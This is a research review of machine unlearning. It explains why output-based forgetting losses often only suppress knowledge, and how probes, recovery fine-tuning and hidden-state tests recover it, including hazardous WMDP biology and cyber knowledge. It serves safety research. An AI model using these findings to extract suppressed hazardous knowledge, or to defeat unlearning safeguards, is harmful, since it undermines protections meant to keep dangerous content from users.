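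*Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) reports a similar pattern in code models of about 7 billion parameters that were trained to forget outdated calls to software libraries. It tested four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent with a retain loss. At every stage of unlearning, linear probes distinguished outdated calls from current ones as well as they did in the original model, and brief fine-tuning brought the outdated calls back. The probe result would be stronger with a control, because a model that had never seen the outdated calls might also distinguish them as unfamiliar code.

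### Reading answers from hidden layers

Held-out facts can show that knowledge survives in the weights, but not where. To locate it, Reisizadeh and colleagues attached a new output layer at each layer of the model. Each one started as a copy of the model's own output layer and was trained to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They then tested each new output layer on forget questions it hadn't been trained on.

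One question in MUSE-News, a benchmark of news articles, is based on a BBC article: in which year did Paul O'Grady host a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish? The answer is 2005. Llama-2-7B output 2004 after NPO and 2000 after SimNPO, but the probe at layer 28 output 2005 both times. One correct year could be luck, but probes in the final layers also scored higher on MUSE-News than the model's own output for every method. That comparison used only 20 questions, a fifth of the 100.

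The same models also went through a recovery test of 75 training steps on a small part of the forget set. The verbatim score measures how closely a model continues an article from its opening, and the question score measures how many of the right keywords it produces:

| Method | Verbatim score | After recovery training | Question score | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
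| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |

NPO's verbatim score looks like nearly perfect forgetting, but the model still produced about two thirds as many of the right keywords as it did before unlearning. Much of the content was still in the output, just not in the original wording.

After recovery training, the models trained with gradient difference and SimNPO had higher verbatim scores than the original model. Recovered memory alone can't explain scores above the original's, so the recovery training must have taught the models something, even if it was only how to continue a news article. Putting a retrained model through the same 75 steps would show how much this learning raises the score. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of NPO's 41.5 is recovered memory.

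On TOFU, with Llama-3.2-1B, probes of the hidden layers revealed more than the output did for almost every method. But the output scores had little room to fall. When Reisizadeh and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer implied the correct one, the original model scored only 26.7, compared with 18.6 for NPO and 15.6 for SimNPO. When they sampled 64 answers to each question, the leakage score was 84.3 for the original model and still about 76 after NPO or SimNPO, so someone who can ask the same question many times has little need for a probe.

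The third benchmark was the biology part of WMDP, with the model Zephyr-7B. Models trained with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO scored close to zero when a language model graded their free-form answers, yet the probes recovered substantial hazardous content. The NPO and SimNPO models had already scored about 42 per cent on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25, which hinted that some of the knowledge remained.

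### Collapse can look like forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that a forget score near zero does not show whether knowledge has been suppressed or erased. They gave the language model Yi-6B a series of 100 forget requests, covering abstracts of scientific papers and code from GitHub. They then trained it once through the whole forget set and measured what returned. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set.

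| Method and learning rate | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after recovery training | Retain set, after unlearning | Retain set, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| GA, 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Random labels, 0.000005 | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| Random labels, 0.00003 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| NPO, 0.000005 | 51.0% | 82.7% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
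| NPO, 0.00003 | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |

Training on random labels replaces the correct tokens with random ones, so it also acts only through the model's outputs. Forget accuracy was 0.1 per cent after training at the lower learning rate and 0.0 per cent at the higher rate. After recovery training, one model scored 80.8 per cent and the other 4.3 per cent, a difference that their forget accuracies did not predict.

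A large shift in hidden states before the recovery test went with poor recovery after it. Xu and colleagues measured how far the average hidden state moved along the two main directions of variation in the original model. For gradient ascent (GA), the mean distance on forget texts was 11.5 at a learning rate of 0.000005 and 133 at 0.00003.

Xu and colleagues describe the recoverable cases as reversible forgetting, in which information was suppressed and not erased. But training on the forget set alone also raised the random-label model's retain accuracy from 0.4 to 65.3 per cent, which suggests that what returned was largely the ability to predict text at all. Much of any abstract can be predicted from ordinary English and general science, so a model retrained without it would still score far above zero. The tables don't include such a model, so they can't show how much of the 80.8 per cent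 was specific to the forgotten texts.

The collapsed GA model fits the definition of erasure awkwardly. It relearned the forget set much more slowly than a working model retrained without those texts probably would, so by that definition the knowledge is gone, but the model lost everything else too. "Irreversible" also means irreversible within this amount of training, since even a random network can learn these texts eventually.

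Xu and colleagues found a more useful exception when they combined gradient difference with WAGLE, which changes only the most influential weights. Forget accuracy fell to 27.8 per cent and retain accuracy to 51.4 per cent. Training on unrelated data then raised them only to 31.5 and 53.5 per cent. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is justified because the test didn't use any forget data. In their main experiments, as little as a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

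Whether a model collapses also depends on the model. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) asked indirect questions about real people, each giving one fact about an unnamed person and asking for another. Training Qwen3-8B with NPO and a penalty for drifting on retained text lowered the match between its direct answers and the reference answers from 0.311 to 0.112. But the model still correctly answered 64.9 per cent of the indirect questions it had got right before this training, and in 92 per cent of cases its written reasoning named the person it was trained to forget.

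The same method brought Llama-3-8B down to 35 per cent on these questions, but the model also scored only 36.5 per cent on questions about the people it was supposed to remember, so the low score is not evidence of better forgetting. Qwen scored 75.8 per cent on the people to be remembered, so even there a good part of the drop was general damage.

### Comparing hidden states with those of retrained models

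A developer can measure damage by comparing the model's hidden states with those of models that never trained on the forget set. *Erased, but Not Gone* does this for ResNet-18 image classifiers that had to forget one of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Put the hidden states for a set of images into the rows of a matrix $X$ for one model and $Y$ for another, after subtracting each column's average. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of rows $i$ and $j$ of $X$, which measures how similar those two images are inside the first model, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same for $Y$. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is then

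$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\, L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies matching similarities and adds up the products, so CKA is high when both models treat the same pairs of images as alike. Rotating one model's representations doesn't change the score, and identical similarity patterns score 1.

The reference was a group of ten retrained models. The recovery test gave each model five images of the forgotten class and counted the passes of training it needed to recognise 90 per cent of new ones:

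| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | CKA with retrained models | Passes until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 | – |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 0.800 | 44–48, in 7 of 10 retrained models |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 4–5, in 3 of 3 runs |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 25–35, in 3 of 3 runs |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | None in 3 runs |

SCRUB trains a classifier so that its outputs differ from the original model's on the forget set and match them elsewhere. It did very well by the usual measures, with 0 per cent accuracy on the forgotten class and 98.98 per cent on the other nine. Its similarity was 0.517, far below the range of 0.777 to 0.836 for pairs of retrained models.

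SCRUB's low CKA similarity to a retrained model shows that their hidden states differ, but not that SCRUB kept the forgotten class. Similarity can be low because a model kept something or because the training badly damaged it. The original model certainly kept the class, yet its similarity was higher, at 0.580. Amnesiac had a similarity of only 0.087 and never recovered.

SCRUB's rapid recovery isn't clear evidence either. By the time it recognised the forgotten class, it got every image from the other classes wrong, which would also happen if it gave all images the same label. SSD is a better case because it recovered earlier than the retrained models and kept about 80 per cent accuracy on the other classes, compared with 36 to 58 per cent for theirs. But SSD weakens selected weights instead of training on an output loss, so it isn't direct evidence about the losses discussed here.

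For language models, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tried to count only the information that survives from the original model. Let $Y$ record whether a text belongs to the forget set, and let $B$ and $U$ be its final hidden states in the original and the unlearned model. They trained one simple probe on $B$ and another on $U$ to predict $Y$, and required the two to make the same predictions. The information that both models share is then

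$$I_\cap = H(Y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H_{f_1}(Y \mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y \mid U)\big]$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ beforehand and the bracket contains the two probes' prediction errors. If half the texts belong to the forget set, the maximum is 1 bit.

On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GA left 0.41 bits of residual information, gradient difference 0.32, NPO 0.26 and SimNPO 0.14, compared with 0.002 for a retrained model. Models with more residual information also tended to be easier to attack by fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.60.

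Goel and colleagues conclude that output scores can mislead. Yet their output score, which compares answers with a retrained model's, ranks these four losses in the same order as the audit, from GA (worst) to SimNPO (best). Developers can apparently learn something about relative success from a good output comparison, even if it doesn't show how much knowledge is left.

The audit is also limited to detecting whether a text belongs to the forget set, which it could do even if the model contained none of the forgotten facts. The near-zero figure for the retrained model is a little puzzling too, because TOFU questions name their authors, and one might expect any model's hidden states to give some clue about which authors are in the forget set. Perhaps that clue has faded by the final layer, the only one measured.

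### When the signal disappears

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) provides the best evidence that these losses change hidden states. It adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gives a model a multiple-choice question and records the hidden state at the end of each option. The average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong options, taken over questions the model is known to answer correctly, defines a direction $w$. For a new question, the model "recognises" the option whose hidden state $x_j$ has the highest score $x_j \cdot w$.

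The readout works well on models that hide what they know. It picked the right option 93 per cent of the time with a model that answers properly only when given a password. After unlearning, it mostly failed. On biology questions, its accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.85 to 0.38 with NPO and 0.36 with RMU, close to the 0.35 it scored on questions the model had never been able to answer. So an output-likelihood loss can remove a strong internal signal, at least in this case. With Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell only partway after NPO, from 0.91 to 0.51.

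Dingeto calls this erasure, meaning that no prompt, password or trigger can bring the knowledge back. Dingeto accepts that fine-tuning may still restore it, so some of this knowledge may only be suppressed in the sense used here. The readout would also miss knowledge behind a closed gate, as in the toy model. The NPO models came from elsewhere and had forgotten more than their intended subject, so general damage may explain part of the fall.

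*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) offers more support for the methods. It tests eight of them on three model families to see whether a model might know the right option but fail to write it in the expected form. If so, the right option would often have the highest score in the model's output layer even when the written answer was wrong. Accuracy by these scores correlated strongly with accuracy in the written answers, so formatting seems to hide little knowledge. The correlation can't rule out a constant gap, though, because it would still be perfect if every model scored exactly ten points higher by one measure. The scores are also outputs, so the finding is compatible with knowledge that is present in earlier layers but doesn't reach the output layer.

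Many researchers have tested RMU, and their results depend heavily on the method they used. Dingeto found almost nothing with a readout after RMU on Qwen, and Goel and colleagues measured only 0.08 bits. The prompting study lists RMU as robust. But Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts by training, and Reisizadeh and colleagues extracted more hazardous biology with probes from the RMU model than from those trained with NPO or SimNPO.

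These findings can all be correct. RMU scrambles hidden states, which could easily break a fixed direction or a simple membership probe. A new output layer can learn to decode the scrambled states if the scrambling is consistent, and further training can undo the scrambling in the weights. Deeb and Roger had already noticed that simple probes fail on RMU models even though the right prompts can still extract the answers. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, and the same caution applies to Dingeto's result for NPO.

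### A test that retrained models fail

A positive result can mislead too. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested image classifiers by restoring features inside them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a hidden state into many features of which only a few are active at a time, to find the features specific to one class. They then moved those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original one:

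$$\hat{h}_j = h^{\text{unl}}_j + \alpha\,\big(h^{\text{orig}}_j - h^{\text{unl}}_j\big)$$

Knowledge of the forgotten class counted as suppressed if the classifier recognised that class again after the restoration. On CIFAR-10, with birds as the forgotten class, training on random labels gave 0 per cent accuracy before the restoration and 100 per cent after it, at each of three layers.

The classifiers retrained without birds also went from 0 per cent to between 95.7 and 99.6 per cent. Jang and colleagues conclude that even retraining fails to delete the class, because the network had already learned about birds from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of images. That earlier training is probably part of the explanation, but retraining was never supposed to remove features that came from it rather than from the forget set.

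The test also inserts part of the knowledge it is meant to detect. It takes the feature values from the original model, which can still recognise birds, and with $\alpha = 10$ it overshoots them, so a feature that is 0 in the unlearned model and 1 in the original is set to 10. If the network responds to such a strong signal, it must still have a path from the feature to the output, but the feature itself may no longer respond to birds. SalUn, one of the approximate methods, reached only 63.3 per cent at the earliest of the three layers, against 95.7 for retraining. Taken literally, this would mean that the SalUn model contains less knowledge of the forget set than a model that never trained on it.

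The random-label result of 100 per cent is at most 4.3 points higher than that of a classifier retrained without the forget set. Without this comparison, a developer who saw the jump from 0 to 100 would have concluded that the model still kept the whole class.

The same confound affects recovery tests on language models. A model retrained without a set of virology papers still has a lot of biology knowledge, so it will learn the missing facts faster than a model with none. A probe may likewise learn the subject from its training questions. Deeb and Roger therefore consider the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with measuring how quickly knowledge returns.

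Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can also reveal the opposite error, where unlearning goes too far. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares methods at the same level of forgetting, using a model small enough to retrain for comparison. Even after a search over 32 settings, GA and NPO raised the loss on the forget set far above the retrained model's. Their outputs had a KL divergence of about 5 to 7 from the retrained model's, compared with 2 to 4 for methods that aim to restore the model's earlier behaviour. Their loss on the retain set fell close to zero, well below the retrained model's, which suggests that the unlearned models had memorised that set.

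At benchmark scale, researchers can train the reference model and give it the same probe or recovery test, as the oracle-matching experiments did. For knowledge from pretraining, training a reference model would mean repeating most of the original training run, so held-out facts are the practical substitute. This substitute works only where the facts are largely independent of each other. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP because some of its questions share information and others test skills. They don't think their method can tell whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

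## Adding a penalty on what hidden states reveal

If the training loss is to register hidden knowledge, the developer has to compute part of it from something other than the output. Hidden states are a natural choice, because the model produces them on every forget text anyway and probes have already found forgotten answers in them. The objective gets a third term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}}$$

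The new term depends on the vectors $h_\ell(x)$ that layer $\ell$ produces on the forget texts, so two models with identical outputs can now receive different losses. (Some methods drop the output-likelihood loss and use the hidden-state term alone.)

A method can use hidden states without including them in the loss. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) compare a model's activations on questions about a person with random noise, and take the average difference as that person's signature, a unit vector $d$. They attach a small module that removes the signature from the activations, $h' = h - \langle h, d\rangle d$, and collect the accompanying refusals. Then they train the model itself to prefer those refusals to its factual answers. The forgetting terms in this training use only output probabilities, and so does their test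 for "true erasure". A model passes if it names the person in at most 5 per cent of its answers and gives the name little probability early in a reply. The toy model with its readout cut would pass such a test.

### Moving every hidden state to one point

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) does put hidden states in the loss. The developer picks a layer, commonly layer 7, and draws a random unit vector $u$ once. Writing $h^0_\ell$ for the original model's hidden state, the loss is

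$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_F\big[\|h_\ell(x) - c\,u\|^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[\|h_\ell(x) - h^0_\ell(x)\|^2\big]$$

Each training step runs a batch of forget texts and a batch of retain texts through the network as far as layer $\ell$. The update moves the forget states towards the fixed point $c\,u$ and keeps the retain states where they were. RMU is fast because its loss doesn't involve the next token, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the later layers. Training took about 12 minutes on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP, while NPO took more than half an hour.

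Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the forget term into two parts. For $m$ hidden states with average $\bar h$,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \|h_j - c\,u\|^2 = \|\bar h - c\,u\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \|h_j - \bar h\|^2$$

One part of the penalty moves the average hidden state to the target, and the other shrinks the differences between the states. If both parts reached zero, the later layers would receive the same vector for every question, so the model would give every question the same answer.

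That is a problem when the forget set and the retain set concern the same people. To test this, Shkabrii and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 invented people, each independently assigned one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. The goal was then to make the model forget the occupations of 256 people but keep the majors. RMU brought accuracy on the occupations close to the 12.5 per cent expected from random guessing, but accuracy on the majors fell from 99 to 19 per cent. Trying other layers and settings did not eliminate this loss. With their own method, the model also forgot the occupations, but accuracy on the majors was still 97 per cent.

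### Independence from the next token

That method, PINT (prefix-representation independence of the next token), requires the last layer's hidden states to contain no information about which token comes next. A model can't reproduce an answer if its hidden states meet this requirement, which is weaker than requiring all the states to be identical.

Take $m$ positions from a batch of forget texts, and let $z_i$ be the last hidden state at position $i$ and $x_i$ the token that follows. Define two tables of similarities:

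$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|z_i - z_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad L_{ij} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_i = x_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how far the two tables agree:

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The matrix $H$ subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when positions with the same next token also have similar hidden states. (The numerator of centred kernel alignment is the same calculation with dot products as the similarities.)

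PINT minimises $\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}$ plus the mean squared distance between the new and original last-layer states on retain texts. The developer sets the bandwidth $\sigma$ once, from the median distance between states in the first batch. Each step draws a forget batch and a retain batch, computes the two terms and updates the weights. PINT has no output-likelihood loss and no prescribed answer, so a model may replace a forgotten fact with a made-up one. For example, one invented author's parents were a florist and a game developer, but a PINT model gave their occupations as actor and professor of literature.

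The penalty's effect depends heavily on the bandwidth $\sigma$. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the median rule gave a $\sigma$ of about 100, and with $\sigma$ at 10 or below the model forgot almost nothing. If $\sigma$ is much smaller than the distances between states, $K$ is close to the identity matrix, so HSIC depends only on the tokens and its gradient vanishes. This is a version of the answer-key problem, because each prompt has one next token and a state that identifies its prompt therefore also determines the token. On a finite forget set with more than one next token, HSIC can reach exactly zero only if prompts with different next tokens share the same hidden state. With a wide bandwidth, HSIC instead measures whether nearby states tend to have the same next token, which is much closer to what a probe could learn and apply to new questions.

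### A bound on memorisation, and its weak point

Shkabrii and colleagues prove that HSIC limits how much of the forgotten text a model can reproduce. Let $\mathrm{EM}$, exact memorisation, be the fraction of forget positions at which the model's most likely token is the right one. Some of these hits need no memory, since words such as "was" and "a" are common. Let $\mathrm{EM}_\perp$ be the fraction the model would get right if the true next token were a random draw from the forget set, about 0.01 on TOFU. Then

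$$\mathrm{EM} - \mathrm{EM}_\perp \le C_\theta \sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$$

For the proof, let $f(z, x)$ be 1 if the model predicts token $x$ from state $z$, and 0 otherwise. Let $X'$ be a next token drawn independently of the hidden state $Z$. The left-hand side equals $\mathbb{E}f(Z, X) - \mathbb{E}f(Z, X')$, the difference between the averages of $f$ under two joint distributions. HSIC is the squared distance between those distributions, measured through the kernels. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the difference by that distance times the norm of $f$. This norm is large when $f$ changes sharply between nearby states. $C_\theta$ is the smallest norm we can get by subtracting from $f$ any part that depends only on the token or only on the state.

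The weak point is that $C_\theta$ depends on the model and can grow as HSIC falls. In the toy model with 100 yes-or-no questions, both quantities can be worked out exactly. With the readout intact, the gate at $g$ and the bandwidth fixed by the median rule,

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1 - e^{-g^2}}{4}, \qquad C_\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - e^{-g^2}}}$$

The bound is therefore $\tfrac12$ for every $g$ above zero. That is exactly the true gap, because the model gets all the answers right and guessing would get half. As the gate moves from 1 to 0.01, HSIC falls from 0.158 to 0.000025, $C_\theta$ rises from 1.26 to 100, and the model still ranks the right answer first on every question. (It is much less sure, with a probability of 0.515 instead of 0.9975.)

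So a low HSIC guarantees nothing unless someone also computes $C_\theta$. Shkabrii and colleagues computed it on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The product was below its starting value at every checkpoint, and both it and exact memorisation fell as they raised the forgetting strength.

### How well PINT forgets

In a more careful comparison than usual, Shkabrii and colleagues ran about 2,400 combinations of method and settings on eight benchmarks. For each method, they plotted the most usefulness it could keep at each level of forgetting. For TOFU and MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, the target was the score of a retrained model, not zero. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that reaches the target without losing any usefulness. PINT averaged 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.90. On questions about MUSE's news articles, however, every method, including PINT,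 lost at least a third of its usefulness before it answered as poorly as the retrained model.

One of the benchmarks doesn't depend on output scores. In an earlier project, Pawelczyk and Sebastian Bordt added random noise to the inputs of some training sequences while pretraining a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Training on the noise leaves a correlation between it and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is absent in a model that wasn't trained on the noise. When PINT was used to unlearn 48 of the sequences, it made the noise undetectable and preserved 91 per cent of the model's usefulness, compared with 63 per cent for the best alternative. This is good evidence that PINT removes at least one kind of trace that a forget score would miss, though a trace of random noise is very different from a fact about a person.

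The paper doesn't report testing whether further training recovers the forgotten knowledge. The nearest substitute is a linear probe, which the researchers trained on the retain set to predict the next token from each layer's hidden states and then applied to the forget set of TOFU's 10 per cent split. Even at the layer where the probe worked best, it recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT than from any other method. The probe can't have memorised the forgotten answers, because it never saw them in training. But it learned only how the retain states encode tokens, and PINT trains the forget states differently. If PINT only changed how the forget states encode the answers, this probe would fail even though one trained on a few of the forgotten questions could still recover the answers. Without a recovery test, the results can't show whether PINT suppresses knowledge or erases it.

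### Training the model against its own probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues use that stronger kind of reader in the training objective itself. Their method, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), attaches a new output layer $\phi_\ell$ to each of several layers $\ell \in P$ and measures how well it predicts the forget texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}(\theta, \phi_\ell) = -\mathbb{E}_F\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\phi_\ell}\big(x_t \mid h_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

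The probes make this loss as small as they can, and the model then tries to make the best probes fail:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{\ell \in P}\min_{\phi_\ell}\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}(\theta, \phi_\ell)\Big]$$

Reisizadeh and colleagues probe layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, and layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of Llama-2-7B on MUSE-News. The probes add about two hours of training on either benchmark, and half as much memory again on TOFU. Since PARS is built on NPO, the natural comparison is with NPO alone. Lower scores are better, and the recovery test is again 75 training steps:

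| Score | NPO | PARS | NPO after recovery training | PARS after recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, answers that imply the right one | 18.6 | 13.0 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| MUSE-News, verbatim | 0.3 | 0.9 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| MUSE-News, questions | 41.3 | 40.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |

On TOFU, PARS starts lower, but the two models tie after recovery training. The MUSE-News result is more encouraging. The two models score nearly the same before recovery training, so an output test would not distinguish them, but the PARS model reproduces much less of the text afterward. Both models had the same 75 steps of recovery training and did equally well on retained questions, so neither re-teaching nor general damage obviously explains the difference. It is still unclear how much of the remaining 26.8 is memory, because the comparison has no retrained model.

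The results in the paper's list of contributions are better than those in its tables. According to the list, PARS lowers the two MUSE-News scores after recovery training by 61 and 19 per cent relative to a version of NPO with sharpness-aware training, a technique meant to resist relearning. The table gives reductions of 35 and 10 per cent. The list also reports perfect forgetting on TOFU, but the table gives 13.0, compared with 26.7 for the original model. For leakage over 64 sampled answers, the list reports a reduction of 82.7 per cent, but the table shows a fall from 84.3 to 73.7, or 13 per cent.

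The paper also reports results from a standard test for whether a text was in the training data. The test compares the log-probabilities of the text's least likely tokens with the model's average at the same position, in standard deviations. On TOFU's forget set, the original model scores −1.8, NPO −3.6 and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower scores as better, but a model that had never seen these texts would hardly find them that improbable, so anyone who checks for abnormally low scores could pick out the forget set at once.

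The formula suggests how this might happen. The probes train on the whole forget set, with no questions held out, and they predict every token in it, including ordinary words. A flexible probe can therefore lower its loss by memorising which answer goes with which question, even if the model no longer contains the answers. To prevent this, the model has to make the hidden states for different questions hard to tell apart, or useless for predicting any text of this kind. Both do damage that forgetting doesn't require. Testing each probe on questions it hadn't trained on, as the paper does in its evaluation, would penalise the model only for answers the probe could not have memorised.

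### The toy model with a closed gate

The three penalties measure different things, but they agree on the toy model. Its table entries $s$ pass through a gate $g$ to give the hidden value $h = gs$, and the readout and blocker weights turn $h$ into an answer. For RMU, set the target point to 0. (Any other target would need a constant added after the gate, which a real layer can supply.)

| Change | RMU penalty on $h$ | HSIC between $h$ and the answers | Loss of the best probe on $h$ | Answers still in the table |
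|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emptied table | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | No |
| Cut readout | 1 | 0.158 | Near 0 | Yes |
| Blocker | 1 | 0.158 | Near 0 | Yes |
| Closed gate | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | Yes |

Each penalty improves on the forget losses, which were equal for all four models, because it distinguishes a cut readout or a blocker from an emptied table. But none of the penalties can distinguish a closed gate from an emptied table, because $h$ is 0 on every question in both cases.

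Worse, the penalties can lead training to close the gate. Gradient ascent closed the gate and left the table almost unchanged, and the same relation between the gate and the table holds for any loss that depends on them only through $h$, including HSIC and the RMU penalty. Training the original toy model on either penalty with small steps will drive the gate towards 0, which gives an almost perfect score on the hidden-state penalty but leaves the table almost unchanged.

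### Why the blind spot moves inward

The same thing can happen at any layer of a real network. Each layer computes its hidden state from the one before:

$$h_\ell = F_\ell(h_{\ell-1};\, \theta_\ell)$$

Suppose the developer penalises whatever $h_\ell$ reveals about the forgotten answers. Training can satisfy this penalty by changing only $\theta_\ell$, so that layer $\ell$ discards the information while $h_{\ell-1}$ stays the same. The penalty misses knowledge that the model blocks before $h_\ell$, just as an output-likelihood loss misses knowledge that the model blocks before the output. If the developer also penalises what $h_{\ell-1}$ reveals, layer $\ell-1$ can discard the information instead.

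In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, a layer adds its result to the previous hidden state instead of replacing it. To remove something from that state, the layer has to add its opposite, much like the toy model's blocker. This uses some of the layer's capacity and may disturb retained answers. Penalizing several layers, as PARS does, makes blocking even harder, because the model has to block the information either before the lowest probed layer or separately before each probed layer.

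PINT addresses only knowledge hidden between the last hidden state and the output. In a language model, knowledge is least likely to be hidden there, because tens of thousands of token scores depend on a few thousand hidden numbers, so almost every direction in the hidden state affects the output. In practice, PINT's gradient also changes the earlier layers, which probably explains the good result with linear probes, but its loss doesn't require those changes. On TOFU, PINT also reads only the positions that predict answer tokens, so it doesn't directly penalize information at the position of the author's name in the question.

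Penalising the hidden states at every layer and position would still miss some suppressed facts. A fact is stored in the weights, and a layer writes it into a hidden state only in response to a prompt. If something blocks the fact inside the layer that stores it, no hidden state on the forget texts contains it, so no function of those states can distinguish the model from one that has lost the fact. The closed gate is an example, because the table entries are weights and $h$ is the first hidden value they reach.

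### What RMU leaves behind

RMU is the best-studied case of a one-layer penalty. Its standard version updates a single weight matrix in each of layers 5, 6 and 7. Every other weight is identical to the original model's, so whatever those weights stored is still there. The later layers only receive a different input. (In the PINT experiments on WMDP, Shkabrii and colleagues restricted their own method to the same three matrices, so the same is true of those models.)

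RMU does well on tests that a disturbance of this kind can defeat. On WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions it scored 31.2 per cent, where guessing gives 25, against 42.5 for NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that linear probes in the benchmark's original tests also found little in its hidden states. Both tests only rank a few options at one position. Probes that write out whole answers got more hazardous biology from the RMU model than from the NPO or SimNPO models. Reisizadeh and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison, so the probes may have learned part of that biology from their own training questions. On TOFU, the RMU model's outputs also leaked more than the original model's across 64 sampled answers per question (96.7 against 84.3), perhaps because its answers vary more and one of them is more likely to be right.

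Multiple choice also hides differences between methods. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang et al., 2025) tested twelve methods on WMDP and found that RMU and NPO models with the same multiple-choice accuracy could differ a lot in their free-form answers. The NPO models' answers revealed less, but partly because NPO had damaged their general ability to write. The NPO models also did much worse than the RMU models at following instructions and at school mathematics.

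Recovery training exposes more of the remaining knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applied Deeb and Roger's test on held-out questions to Llama-3.1-8B. RMU had lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6 to 28.7 per cent, and recovery training raised it back to 54.6 per cent.

The evidence on whether RMU is worse than the output losses in this respect conflicts. Fan and colleagues found that RMU and its relatives recovered more than gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO after training on forget data, while RMU held out better than NPO against training on unrelated tasks when they measured multiple-choice accuracy. The tests on held-out questions mostly show the reverse for forget data:

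| Accuracy after recovery training | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| GA | 57.0 | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 57.1 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |

Fan and colleagues trained on samples of the forget texts without holding out any facts for testing, so their scores may partly reflect facts the model relearned from those samples. In the held-out tests, RMU's lead on biology may partly reflect general damage to the model, which scored only 45.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 51.9 for NPO and 65.1 for the original model. Neither result supports the idea that a hidden-state penalty at one layer removes the knowledge.

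### Directions that recover slowly

A developer could also choose which changes to hidden states to make according to how slowly further training undoes them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tracks hidden states along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, in descending order. Unlearning mostly moved the states along the first few of these, and recovery training often reversed more than 90 per cent of that movement. A simplified analysis in the paper, which treats the network as linear near its starting weights, gives the recovered share along component $k$ after $n$ training steps as

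$$1 - \exp(-a\,\sigma_k^2\, n)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $a$ a constant. By the time a leading direction has recovered by 90 per cent, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered by only 2.3 per cent.

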